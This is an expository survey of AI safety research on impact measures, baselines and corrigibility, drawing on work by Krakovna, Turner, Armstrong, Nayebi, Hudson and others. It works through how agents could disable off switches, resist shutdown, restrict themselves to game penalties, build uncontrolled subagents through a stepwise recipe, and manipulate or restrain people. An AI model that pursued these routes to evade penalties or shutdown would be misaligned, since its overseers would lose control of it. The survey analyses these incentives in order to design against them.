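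A simple alternative is to compare the next state with the current one. This gives the right answer at the red light, since the pedestrian is alive now and would still be alive if the car braked. But it also gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. In the off-switch example, the auxiliary function has a value of 250 while the agent is running. If the agent let people switch it off, that value would fall to 0 and the agent would receive a penalty of 250. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, an agent that does nothing ends up shut down in both of the cases being compared, so accepting shutdown carries no penalty.

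### Which effects an agent should undo

Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase both count as offsetting, but people want only the first, because opening the door was just a means of getting to the store, whereas saving the vase was the task. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Neither baseline can distinguish the two cases, because neither contains any information about what the task is.

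Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's effects. The agent should receive this reward in every state where the task is complete, as in the earlier calculation, where it earned reward for each step that the vase stayed intact. They argue that this is a reasonable demand on designers, who have to describe what the agent should do anyway. However, Filan's objection about the cancer cure still applies.

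For designers who can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna has suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase, the baseline becomes a world in which the vase is already safe and the agent does nothing from then on. Breaking the vase would then depart from the baseline. An agent going to the store receives no reward until it arrives, so the baseline remains a closed house with an intact vase, and the agent has a reason to shut the door.

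This hybrid still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task. Otherwise, an agent could start something that causes harm later, just before collecting a reward, and the harm would become part of the new baseline. The rewards also have to be rare, because a small reward for every bit of progress would restart the baseline at almost every step and make it behave much like the stepwise one. The agent also has some control over when its reference point moves, since its own actions bring about the reward.

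The inaction baseline has a practical disadvantage too. The designer can calculate the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, so the penalty fits the kind of reward that standard learning methods use. The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. The designer can avoid this by picking a single state at random from the inaction rollout and using it throughout, or by calculating one penalty at the start that compares a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction. The second option requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

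### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues base their measure on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. Their agent gets extra reward, added to its task reward, for being able to complete a randomly drawn future task. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and it is worth γ*ⁿ* if the agent is *n* steps away from that state.

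Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. Consider a world that changes from state *x*₀ to state *x*₁ unless the agent prevents it, and can never change back. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent will prevent the change if

F(*x*₀) > (1 − γ) × F(*x*₁),

where F is the probability of each future task. At a γ of 0.99, the agent interferes unless people are at least 100 times less likely to want the old state than the new one.

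To prevent this, they add an imaginary reference agent. It follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the task and for as many steps as the real agent has taken. Both agents then head for the goal of the future task, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the task is worth

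γ^max(*n*, *n*′),

where *n*′ is the number of steps that the reference agent needs. If *n*′ is 8 and γ is 0.99, the task is worth 0.92 to an agent that needs 8 steps or fewer, and 0.89 to one that needs 12. If the reference agent can't reach the goal at all, the task is worth nothing. The agent therefore gains nothing by saving sushi that the customer would have eaten.

Krakovna and colleagues also define interference formally. They remove the task reward and ask whether any policy then scores higher than the baseline policy. No policy can do so in a deterministic world, because max(*n*, *n*′) is never less than *n*′, and an agent that follows the baseline policy always achieves exactly *n*′.

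They compared the method with an agent that had no extra reward and one that earned extra reward for being able to return to the start. The tests were the sushi belt, a vase on the shortest path, the box, and two puzzles with two or three coins and an equal number of boxes. In the puzzles, the agent could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it couldn't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

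| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

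The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three coins. The approximate method estimated the value of future tasks with a small neural network, which made it less reliable but let it handle the larger puzzle.

These results are stronger than the 2018 ones in two ways. First, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight on the extra reward that still let the agent complete its task, which a designer could do in practice, instead of choosing the weight by looking at the side effects. Second, the agent learned what the no-op does from its own experience instead of having a perfect model of inaction. In states where it hadn't tried the no-op, it assumed that nothing would change.

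The experiments did not compare the inaction baseline with the stepwise one, though, and they did not include the door. The case for returning to the inaction baseline therefore depends on the examples. Krakovna and colleagues also show that in deterministic worlds their method creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with truncated differences. In the earlier experiments, an agent using that measure with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt and disabled the off switch. The new method therefore probably shares both faults, though the 2020 paper includes neither test.

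### Agents that restrict themselves

Attainable utility depends on what the agent is able to do, so an agent can change its penalty by making itself less capable. Armstrong shows this in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) with a robot that earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight steps away. The only auxiliary function gives 1 for standing on a red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it on the way to the blue one, and ends seven steps away again.

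At *n* steps from the red button, the auxiliary function is worth γ*ⁿ*. Each step towards or away from the button changes that value, and the robot pays for the change. The penalties for consecutive steps add up to γ³ − γ⁷ on the way in and the same on the way out. If γ is 0.9, the total is

2 × (0.729 − 0.478) ≈ 0.50.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 14 turns, at no cost in time, and has to move south to reach the red button. The earliest it could press the button is then turn 15, so the auxiliary value falls from γ⁷ to γ¹⁵ and the robot pays

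0.478 − 0.206 ≈ 0.27.

After that it can walk to the blue button without penalty. From anywhere on the way, it could get into position before the block ends, so its steps don't affect how soon it could press the red button. The robot therefore prefers to restrict itself, although it never intended to go south. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward to limit its own later choices. Others could exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

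The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same flaw. In both, the reference robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot is penalized whenever it comes closer than that. This gives it an incentive to make sure it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the deviation measure. The penalty depends on a calculation of the best the agent could do, which the agent can influence by changing its options. A penalty that compared only states would be an ordinary reward function, even with a baseline that restarts at every step, and the agent would have no reason to restrict itself. But according to the post, whether the agent counts as time-consistent depends partly on how the designer describes the state. A designer could record "can't go south" as a feature of the state instead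 of a change in the agent's options. The agent would then count as time-consistent, but it would still put itself in a state where it couldn't go south.

One commenter thought the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. If an outside system calculated it and ignored the restriction, the robot would gain nothing from the restriction. If the system took the restriction into account, the robot might try to convince the system of something much broader, for instance that the robot would never take any action with a large penalty.

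### Building a subagent

An agent can also delegate its task to another machine. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, an agent that always takes the no-op receives no penalty in a deterministic world, because its action is the same as the reference action. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this holds for every deviation measure. An agent could therefore build a subagent, then do nothing while the subagent pursues the task without any limit on its impact.

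The agent still has to avoid a penalty while it is building. Suppose it is eight steps from the red button, and the auxiliary function again rewards it for getting that button pressed. It could proceed as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The agent could still reach the red button in eight steps, so its attainable utility hasn't changed.
2. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns and watch. If the agent heads straight for the red button, the subagent will stay out of its way. Otherwise the subagent will do whatever the task requires.
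3. It attaches the legs. If the agent now pursued the auxiliary function, it would still need eight steps, so the penalty is zero again.
4. It does nothing, and the subagent is free to act.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If a subagent standing next to the red button obeyed orders, the agent could have the button pressed in one step, and with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility would rise from 0.43 to 0.9. A subagent that ignores orders leaves the value at 0.43. The penalty therefore favours subagents that their maker can't direct, which is a bad property for a safety measure.

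Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline needs rollouts anyway, and that these would detect many subagents. A rollout of inaction includes whatever the subagent does while the agent does nothing. If the auxiliary function rewarded any press of the red button, and the subagent was going to press it, the agent would be penalized for building the subagent. Designers could also include an auxiliary function that rewards reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

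Armstrong answered that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline only from the moment the agent builds the subagent. Unlike the agent, which must avoid gaining the ability to press the red button, the subagent only has to avoid pressing it. The subagent could, for example, acquire the power to teleport, as long as it didn't use that power to raise an auxiliary reward. Armstrong also argued that some penalty from the subagent isn't enough to stop the agent from building it, because the agent compares this penalty with those of its other options. If designers set λ low enough for the agent to do anything useful, building a precisely controlled subagent might still be the lowest-penalty way to complete the task.

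Krakovna accepted that the comparison matters and claimed only that building a subagent would incur some penalty. The comparison is worse on the winding road, because an agent that hands over the driving is no longer penalized each time somebody turns the wheel.

Measures that don't refer to the agent's own abilities, which the post calls non-indexical, do better as long as they use the inaction baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, for example, tracks a long list of variables such as air pressure and share prices, so it detects a change whether the agent or its subagent caused it. Under the stepwise baseline even these measures fail, because the two states being compared are identical when the agent does nothing.

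### A baseline made of beliefs

All these examples assume that the agent knows the state of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to an assistant that has only beliefs about it. The assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch, wait for a person to approve the action, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. In order of weight, they reward

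1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. having a low impact;
5. completing the task.

The impact penalty is the average, over a set of auxiliary utilities *u*, of

|E(*u* | reference belief) − E(*u* | belief after the action)|.

The two versions of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* use different reference beliefs. In the 2025 version, Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the reference is the assistant's current belief. The 2026 workshop version uses the stepwise baseline, where the reference is what the assistant would predict for the next step if it did nothing and everything else carried on.

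The difference matters when the world changes by itself. Suppose the only auxiliary utility is 1 if the power is on and 0 if it is off. The power is on now, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it will fail at the next step. The expected utility is 1 under the current belief and 0.7 under the prediction. The 2025 penalty is 0.3 for an outcome that leaves the risk alone and 0 for one that prevents the failure, which creates the incentive for interference. The 2026 penalty is 0 for leaving the risk alone and 0.3 for preventing the failure.

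Nayebi argues that the assistant can't shift the newer reference point by its choice of policy, because the environment determines what happens when it does nothing. Separate monitors could predict that outcome in practice. But the prediction starts from the assistant's current belief, which reflects all its earlier actions. If it opened a door at an earlier step, the open door is part of the reference point. The penalty also covers only one step ahead, so it would not count a vase falling from a tower unless one of the auxiliary utilities measured the fall.

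Nayebi proves that in a game with a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, has an impact penalty of zero and, within those limits, does its task as well as it can. This requires large enough gaps between the weights α₁ to α₅:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅;

α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅;

α₄ > 2*B*α₅ / *c*,

where *B* is the largest possible task utility and *c* is the smallest impact penalty above zero. If *B* is 1, *c* is 0.1 and the task has a weight of 1, then low impact needs a weight above 20. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would satisfy all the conditions. If *c* is very small, Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to a fixed step or ignoring those below a threshold.

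With such weights, the assistant will give up any amount of task utility to avoid the smallest measurable impact, so whether it can do anything useful depends on the auxiliary utilities. The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message with no measured impact.

The result for many rounds allows for errors in the assistant's learning and planning, but its conditions are demanding. Nayebi shows in the appendix that suitable weights exist only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2, and that this limit falls to 1/3 or lower once the impact term is included. At a γ of 1/3, a reward five steps away counts for 0.4 per cent of an immediate one, whereas Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996. For higher values of γ, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of the rewards.

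The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it multiplies the errors by the sum of 1/γ*ᵗ* over all rounds *t*, counting from zero. With a γ of 0.3 and ten rounds, that sum is about 73,000, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

A further guarantee, that people benefit overall, assumes that they shut the assistant down whenever they expect it to do harm. When the assistant makes errors, the guarantee also requires the worst expected task utility in any safe round to be at least *B*. Since *B* is also the maximum, this worst value must equal *B*, and the formula for the permitted error then gives zero.

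The framework requires every agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same five utilities. This closes the subagent loophole by assumption, and the designers would have to enforce the requirement. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that somebody may have tampered with, whether it will ever break the safety conditions, though an agent's behaviour can be checked efficiently over a limited number of steps. The 2025 version describes the framework as implementable on current language models, but the 2026 version states that the results are not a turn-key solution for them.

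## What counts as doing nothing

Every baseline built on inaction needs a default action for the agent in the reference case and a moment when the agent starts taking it. Both choices matter in a moving car, but neither matters much for a robot in a quiet room, where nothing changes if it stands still.

On the winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline also lets the agent spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because a crash would spill it anyway. Other defaults and starting moments give different answers:

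| What the agent does in the reference case | From when | What happens to the car | Does spilling coffee cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The latest step | It crashes | No |
| Nothing | The start, with the car parked | It stays parked | Yes |
| Nothing | The start, with the car on a highway | It crashes | No |
| Follows the road | The latest step | It drives on | Yes |

Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent taking over from a human driver on a highway. Using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't help there, because the car is already moving. They consider inaction a safe default for a cleaning robot, but potentially disastrous in tasks that need continuous control. They think researchers have to find safe baselines for such tasks before impact measures can be used in them.

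The stepwise baseline assigns no penalty to the no-op. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent driving a car may therefore conclude that letting go of the wheel is its least disruptive action, even if this causes a crash.

The no-op can also distort predictions about the agent's own actions. Lindner and colleagues point out that in an inaction rollout the agent can jump but can't plan its landing, so a harmless jump looks like a fall. They suggest the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead. This would account for the agent landing safely, but the penalty would then depend on the policy it is supposed to shape.

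### When any action changes everything

In a chaotic environment, a tiny disturbance can lead to a completely different state. A robot that crosses a room may change the weather weeks later. If the baseline is a single run of the world without the robot, the actual world will differ from it in many ways, however careful the robot is. Lindner and colleagues argue that this pushes an agent towards never acting.

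Suppose a robot earns 10 for crossing a room by a route that breaks a vase, and 9 for going round the vase. Any movement changes the weather, which the deviation measure counts as 20, and a broken vase adds 1. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the options are worth

standing still: 0;

going round the vase: 9 − 20λ;

breaking the vase: 10 − 21λ.

The robot breaks the vase if the weight λ is below about 0.48 and stands still if it is higher. Going round is better than breaking the vase only if λ is above 1, but at those values both are worse than standing still, so no weight makes the robot go round. If the measure ignored the weather, any weight above 1 would make it go round.

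*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed λ with one that the system calibrates as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Calibration alone would not help this robot, because no value of λ gives the right behaviour. But the method also lets designers replace attainable utilities with other scoring functions, and a function that ignored ordinary weather would solve the problem.

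Chaos matters less if only unusual actions set it off. Lindner and colleagues contrast moving, which almost every task requires, with firing a weapon, which few tasks do. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents become better at prediction. A robot with a crude model of the world doesn't foresee the change in the weather, but one with a powerful physics engine might. Making the agent worse at prediction is a poor remedy, because it needs good predictions to avoid real side effects.

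Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to describe the world in coarse terms helps only in part. The weather is already a fairly coarse feature, and the deviation measure would still have to distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather, though the same chaotic process can produce both. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its description of the world, in which case the designer would no longer control the level of detail.

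### Comparing many possible states in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living square survives if it has two or three living neighbours and otherwise dies. These rules can produce patterns that stay still, repeat, travel across the grid or grow chaotically.

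Wainwright and Eckersley add an agent that moves around and creates or removes living cells. It earns 3 points for each new living cell in a blue goal area and 1 for each red cell it removes. The reward does not depend on the green patterns nearby, which the agent can easily destroy. Some levels contain spawners, which create new life at random and fill their surroundings with yellow cells.

Even the no-op has effects in SafeLife, because no cell can come to life or die in the eight squares around the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) notes that an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. An agent that stands still beside a pattern therefore has a different effect from one that isn't there.

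To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare two distributions of states. When an episode ends, they let the grid run on and record 1,000 states. They then run a copy of the starting grid for the same time without the agent's actions and record another 1,000. The comparison assumes that the dynamics are approximately ergodic, meaning that one long run visits different states about as often as many separate runs would. They expect this to hold because the patterns on these small grids usually settle down or keep changing over much shorter periods.

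Suppose a square near a spawner contains a yellow cell in 300 of the states without the agent and 310 of the states with it. The densities are 0.30 and 0.31, which differ by only 0.01. If we instead compared one random state from each set, the square would differ with probability

0.30 × 0.69 + 0.70 × 0.31 ≈ 0.42.

A single run would therefore often suggest that the agent had changed the square when it had made almost no difference.

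The deviation measure is the earth-mover distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving density around the grid. Moving one cell's worth of density by *d* squares adds tanh(*d*/5) to the distance, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Creating or removing a cell adds 1. Nudging a pattern therefore increases the distance much less than destroying it, and disturbing a chaotic region increases it little if the region soon recovers.

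Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only for testing. Training an agent on it would require a full simulation of the environment, and might teach the agent to do well on this particular measure instead of avoiding side effects in general. They trained their agents with a much simpler starting-state penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its original condition, excluding the goals and the agent itself. The table shows scores as fractions of the maximum possible, averaged over 100 levels of each kind, with each level played ten times.

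| Task | λ | Performance | Effect on green cells | Effect on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 protected some of the green cells and reduced performance slightly. With spawners, even a weight of 0.5 raised the effect on yellow cells from 0.09, about the level of sampling noise, to 0.91. The agent was interfering by destroying new yellow cells to bring the grid back towards its starting state. At a weight of 1.5, it did almost nothing. In a separate test where the agent only had to reach an exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without making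 it any safer.

These results show how badly a starting-state penalty can do in a world that changes by itself, but not whether an agent would behave well if trained against a distribution of inaction states. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues recommended a similar comparison, between each state's probability under the agent's actions and its probability under the baseline's. They knew of no impact measure that made this comparison. It would also handle Krakovna's example of a customer who has a 10 per cent chance of eating the sushi. If the agent doesn't change that chance, the two distributions match and there is no penalty, whether or not the customer comes.

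Later work on SafeLife used other methods. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation there, in randomly generated levels with many possible side effects. Turner cited the work as evidence that designers can make a lot of progress without telling an agent which things matter, but added that the method would miss a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the damage wouldn't affect what the agent could achieve. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a task-independent safe agent, then transfers it to several tasks in the same environment.

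### People who react to the agent

People also respond to what an agent does, and a designer has to decide whether the reference case should include their responses. Turner calls an agent clingy if it avoids causing certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them.

Suppose a household robot moves a vase to a place where there is a 30 per cent chance that a resident will break it. If the penalty for a broken vase is 10 and people's reactions count as part of the robot's impact, moving the vase has an expected penalty of 3. The robot would gain by locking the resident out of the room, as long as doing so lowered its score by less than 3. If people's reactions don't count, the robot has no reason to lock anyone out. But if its task requires a broken vase, it can avoid the penalty of 10 by persuading or threatening the resident into breaking it.

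Turner tried to separate the agent's effects from other people's by comparing two outcomes at every step: what happens if the agent follows its plan through that step, and what happens if it stops one step earlier. The agent is penalized for an effect only if the latest step causes it and the effect also occurs under the full plan. Without the second condition, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and then caught it would be penalized for breaking it. The comparison leaves out what people choose to do in response, so the agent has no reason to restrain them.

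Turner acknowledged that this makes the measure useless if the agent can manipulate people. But holding the agent responsible for everything that follows from its actions gives it a reason to take away people's freedom. Turner thought this trade-off might be fundamental, because a penalty would have to distinguish forcing somebody at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they decide to break it. Making that distinction seems to require a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

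Krakovna agreed that ignoring people's reactions could encourage manipulation, but doubted that counting them would necessarily lead an agent to control people. Restraining somebody is itself a large effect. In the example, if locking the resident out carried a penalty of 5, the robot would do better to accept the expected penalty of 3, or to leave the vase alone. A penalty that included reactions might encourage an agent not to influence people unduly.

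Krakovna suggested that the real trade-off was between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but lets the agent manipulate people, while the inaction baseline penalizes manipulation but can encourage offsetting. Turner replied that it was hard to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. If the penalty measured distance from everything that would have happened without the agent, it would tie people to one particular history. In her example, an agent deflects an asteroid and people go on acting afterwards. In the reference case the asteroid hits and they don't, so every later human action adds to the difference.

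Her objection makes clinginess less certain than Turner first suggested, but only if the deviation measure gives enough weight to people's freedom. If locking a door counted as a deviation of only 1, the robot would still lock the resident out. Neither found a rule that avoided both incentives without judging how much weight that freedom should get.

### People whom inaction leaves in danger

A reader of Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) asked whether a baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, since letting somebody die by doing nothing seems different from not causing a death. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If somebody would die even if the agent were never deployed, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen would usually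 require human input about each environment, which impact measures are designed to avoid.

A system from 2025 shows what follows when somebody needs help. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, use small grid worlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who broke a water vat to save a child inside. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 at each step. It can go round a vat or smash it. The penalty for an action *a* in state *s* is

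the average of |min(0, Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, no-op))|

over a set of random reward functions. This is the stepwise no-op again, with a truncated difference that counts only losses.

Leaving a person in a vat has a penalty of zero, because the no-op would leave them there too. Tong and colleagues therefore add an empathy reward, which is the average of

Q*ᵢ*(other's state, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(other's state, no-op).

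The agent uses its own experience to estimate the value of the other person's position. It can get trapped by entering a vat, so it can learn that being trapped makes many goals unreachable. Freeing somebody then scores higher than the no-op.

| Layout and measurement | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left unbroken | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
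| Person in a vat on the way: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the route: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The agent with only the task reward smashed the vat on its route to take a shortcut, which freed the person inside. The penalty alone made it leave both people trapped. Adding empathy made it rescue both, and the penalty still kept it from smashing empty vats.

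The protection was weaker when vats stood in a C shape with nobody inside. The penalty raised the proportion of vats left unbroken only from 50 to 67 per cent, although the path that Tong and colleagues show for this layout goes round the vats. The tests also don't include the hard cases for a no-op. The other person never moves, and nothing else changes unless the agent acts, so comparing with the no-op gives the same result as comparing with the current state. An agent in these worlds can't crash by doing nothing, and it has nobody to manipulate.

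### When another person's inaction begins

Krakovna and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about which reference point matches what people mean by impact. Shah thought that news affects people when it changes how good they expect their future to be, so the natural comparison is with what they expected. Krakovna answered that this comparison measures the impact on a person from every source. On a crowded bus, one passenger might step on your foot while another steals your wallet. To find the first passenger's impact, you would compare what happened with a case where that passenger did nothing and the thief still took your wallet.

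Shah replied with a traffic example. If other drivers' inaction begins now, they all fall unconscious at the wheel and accidents block the roads. Compared with that, every driver who stays awake is doing you an enormous favour. Krakovna suggested starting the inaction earlier, so that the other drivers never leave their garages. Shah then asked how to choose that starting moment for a person, whose life isn't divided into episodes with clear beginnings as a simulated agent's is. The roads would also always be empty in this reference case, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

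Suppose a journey takes 30 minutes in ordinary traffic, 20 on empty roads and 120 if the other drivers crash.

| What the other drivers do in the reference case | Journey time | Their measured effect on you |
|---|---|---|
| Stop driving now | 120 minutes | Save you 90 minutes |
| Never leave home | 20 minutes | Cost you 10 minutes |
| Drive as you expected | 30 minutes | None |

The last answer is the most intuitive, but Krakovna pointed out that it is also a counterfactual that requires a lot of information from people, whose expectations may be unclear. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no obvious way to turn the idea into code, and offered it as an account of what people call impactful rather than as a baseline for a penalty.

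An agent could also easily change what people expect. If a robot announced that it was going to break a vase, or broke vases often enough, the next breakage would match people's expectations.

### Replacing the no-op with another policy

Designers could avoid the unsafe no-op by writing a safe default policy for each task, such as following the road when driving. Lindner and colleagues think expert knowledge could provide such policies, but warn that writing them takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues add that a policy like following the road is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Specifying safe driving in detail is also part of the work that an impact measure was supposed to save the designer.

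An operator who benefits from a small penalty shouldn't be able to choose the default after seeing the penalty, because they would pick whichever default made the intended action look least risky. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes charging a toll for AI agents' actions, prevents this by writing the default into a contract in advance. For each intended action, the default is the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent least in the outside world. For an agent about to send a payment, this might be preparing the payment for somebody to approve. Somebody still has to decide what counts as the same intent.

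Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each step. This policy would represent what normally happens, and the full agent would try to improve on it. A mediocre driving policy would keep the car on the road, so the agent could steer without a large penalty but would still be penalized for spilling coffee. However, the agent isn't penalized for anything the weaker policy does. If the weaker policy often spills coffee, the agent can too. If designers train the weaker policy on a reward that ignores vases, it will probably break them, and the agent can then break them without penalty.

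*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses an even weaker policy as a standard of performance. Its "uninformed policy" contains no information about the environment or the designer's goals, like a neural network with random initial settings. Such a policy performs poorly but also lacks the information needed to cause extremely bad outcomes. This is reassuring where causing a disaster takes skill, but not in a task like driving, where steering at random is about as likely to cause a crash as not steering at all.

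The reference could also be a policy of deferring to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for a setting where the agent can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. On the winding road, the human would drive, which is a much safer default than letting go of the wheel. Like the uninformed policy, this baseline sets a standard for the agent's performance, so it would need a deviation measure before it could penalize side effects. The agent would also have to predict what the human would do in situations where it had never handed over control.

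## Comparing with a refused update or with randomly drawn human values

An agent that can hand a decision to a person at any time has a reference case that could really happen. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) applies a similar idea to updates, which are changes to the agent's goal and include shutdown. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, and its reward for each action is what that action would be worth if it refused. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that people send through designated channels.

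In Hudson's example, a robot has to reach a target. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a switch away from the direct path disables these requests. A robot rewarded only for reaching the target walks straight there and ignores any request. If its designers forbid it to ignore requests, it detours to the switch and disables them. If they reward it for shutting down, it keeps stepping back onto the tile until a request comes. Penalising both tricks would work here, but not in a world where the designers couldn't list every trick.

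### How the construction works

The designers start from the agent's original goal and change it in four steps:

1. They split every action into two versions. One refuses any update that arrives while the agent is acting, and the other accepts it.
2. They estimate Q(*s*, *a*, refuse), the total reward that the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action *a* in state *s*, refused updates and went on pursuing that goal.
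3. They pay the agent this amount for either version of the action, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts updates.
4. They set the discount factor to 0, so that only the payment for the present action counts.

The new reward is therefore

Q(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ, if the agent accepts updates;

Q(*s*, *a*, refuse), if it refuses them.

Suppose the target is worth 10, the tile requests a shutdown half the time, and the detour to the switch costs 1. With a δ of 0.5, the robot's four options are worth

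| Route | Updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| By the switch | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| By the switch | Accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot goes straight to the target under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts shutdown under the transformed one. Any δ above zero has this effect, because the bonus is the same on both routes. The robot also earns the bonus whether or not it receives a shutdown request, so it has no reason to provoke one.

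By the same calculation, the delivery robot gains nothing by pausing itself. After bad news, its task is worth 6 if it refuses updates, and forcing a button press would reduce this to 5.5. The robot also gains nothing from a device that presses the button after bad news. In the reference case, it refuses the shutdown and makes its deliveries on both good and bad days, so the device lowers its score from 10 to 9.75.

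In the reference case, requests still arrive, and the only difference is that the agent's goal doesn't change. The agent therefore bets more sensibly than one that plans as if nobody will press the button. For example, the agent would decline the sealed paperclip bet because it would work out that a press is likely. But it would still accept the same bet if the outcome depended on whether its goal changed.

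Refusal is also an action the agent can take, so designers can test the predictions by letting it refuse sometimes. An expectation conditional on no press is harder to test when a press is nearly certain.

### What the theorem requires

Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible if the goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on its own survival. A goal is formally corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive updates, from any set of future states, would never change which actions are best. The transformed goal meets this condition because its reward is already calculated as if updates were refused.

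The theorem's second part is that, until the first update request arrives, an agent with the transformed goal can perform as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. This requires the outside world to respond to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. The condition would fail if, for example, customers avoided a robot that they knew would refuse to shut down. Hudson expects such failures to favour the corrigible agent, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

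The proof doesn't rule out every reason to disable a shutdown channel. If the switch in the example lay on a shortcut that added 0.1 to the robot's reward, the robot would take it and disable the requests. Hudson notes that the agent isn't discouraged from blocking updates even when doing so leaves its reward unchanged, so designers have to ensure that disrupting their channels lowers the reward at least slightly. Holtman's factory agent needed the same protection.

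The agent also has no reason to prepare for an update. On the building site, it would still make the machines that ignore the shutdown button, because they are slightly better for its task. An extended version of the transformation lets the agent refuse updates to every agent it creates as well as to itself, so in the reference case an obedient machine is no more likely to be switched off than a disobedient one. It also adds a penalty for creating an agent that isn't corrigible or that would create others that aren't, and this penalty is larger than any possible difference in task value.

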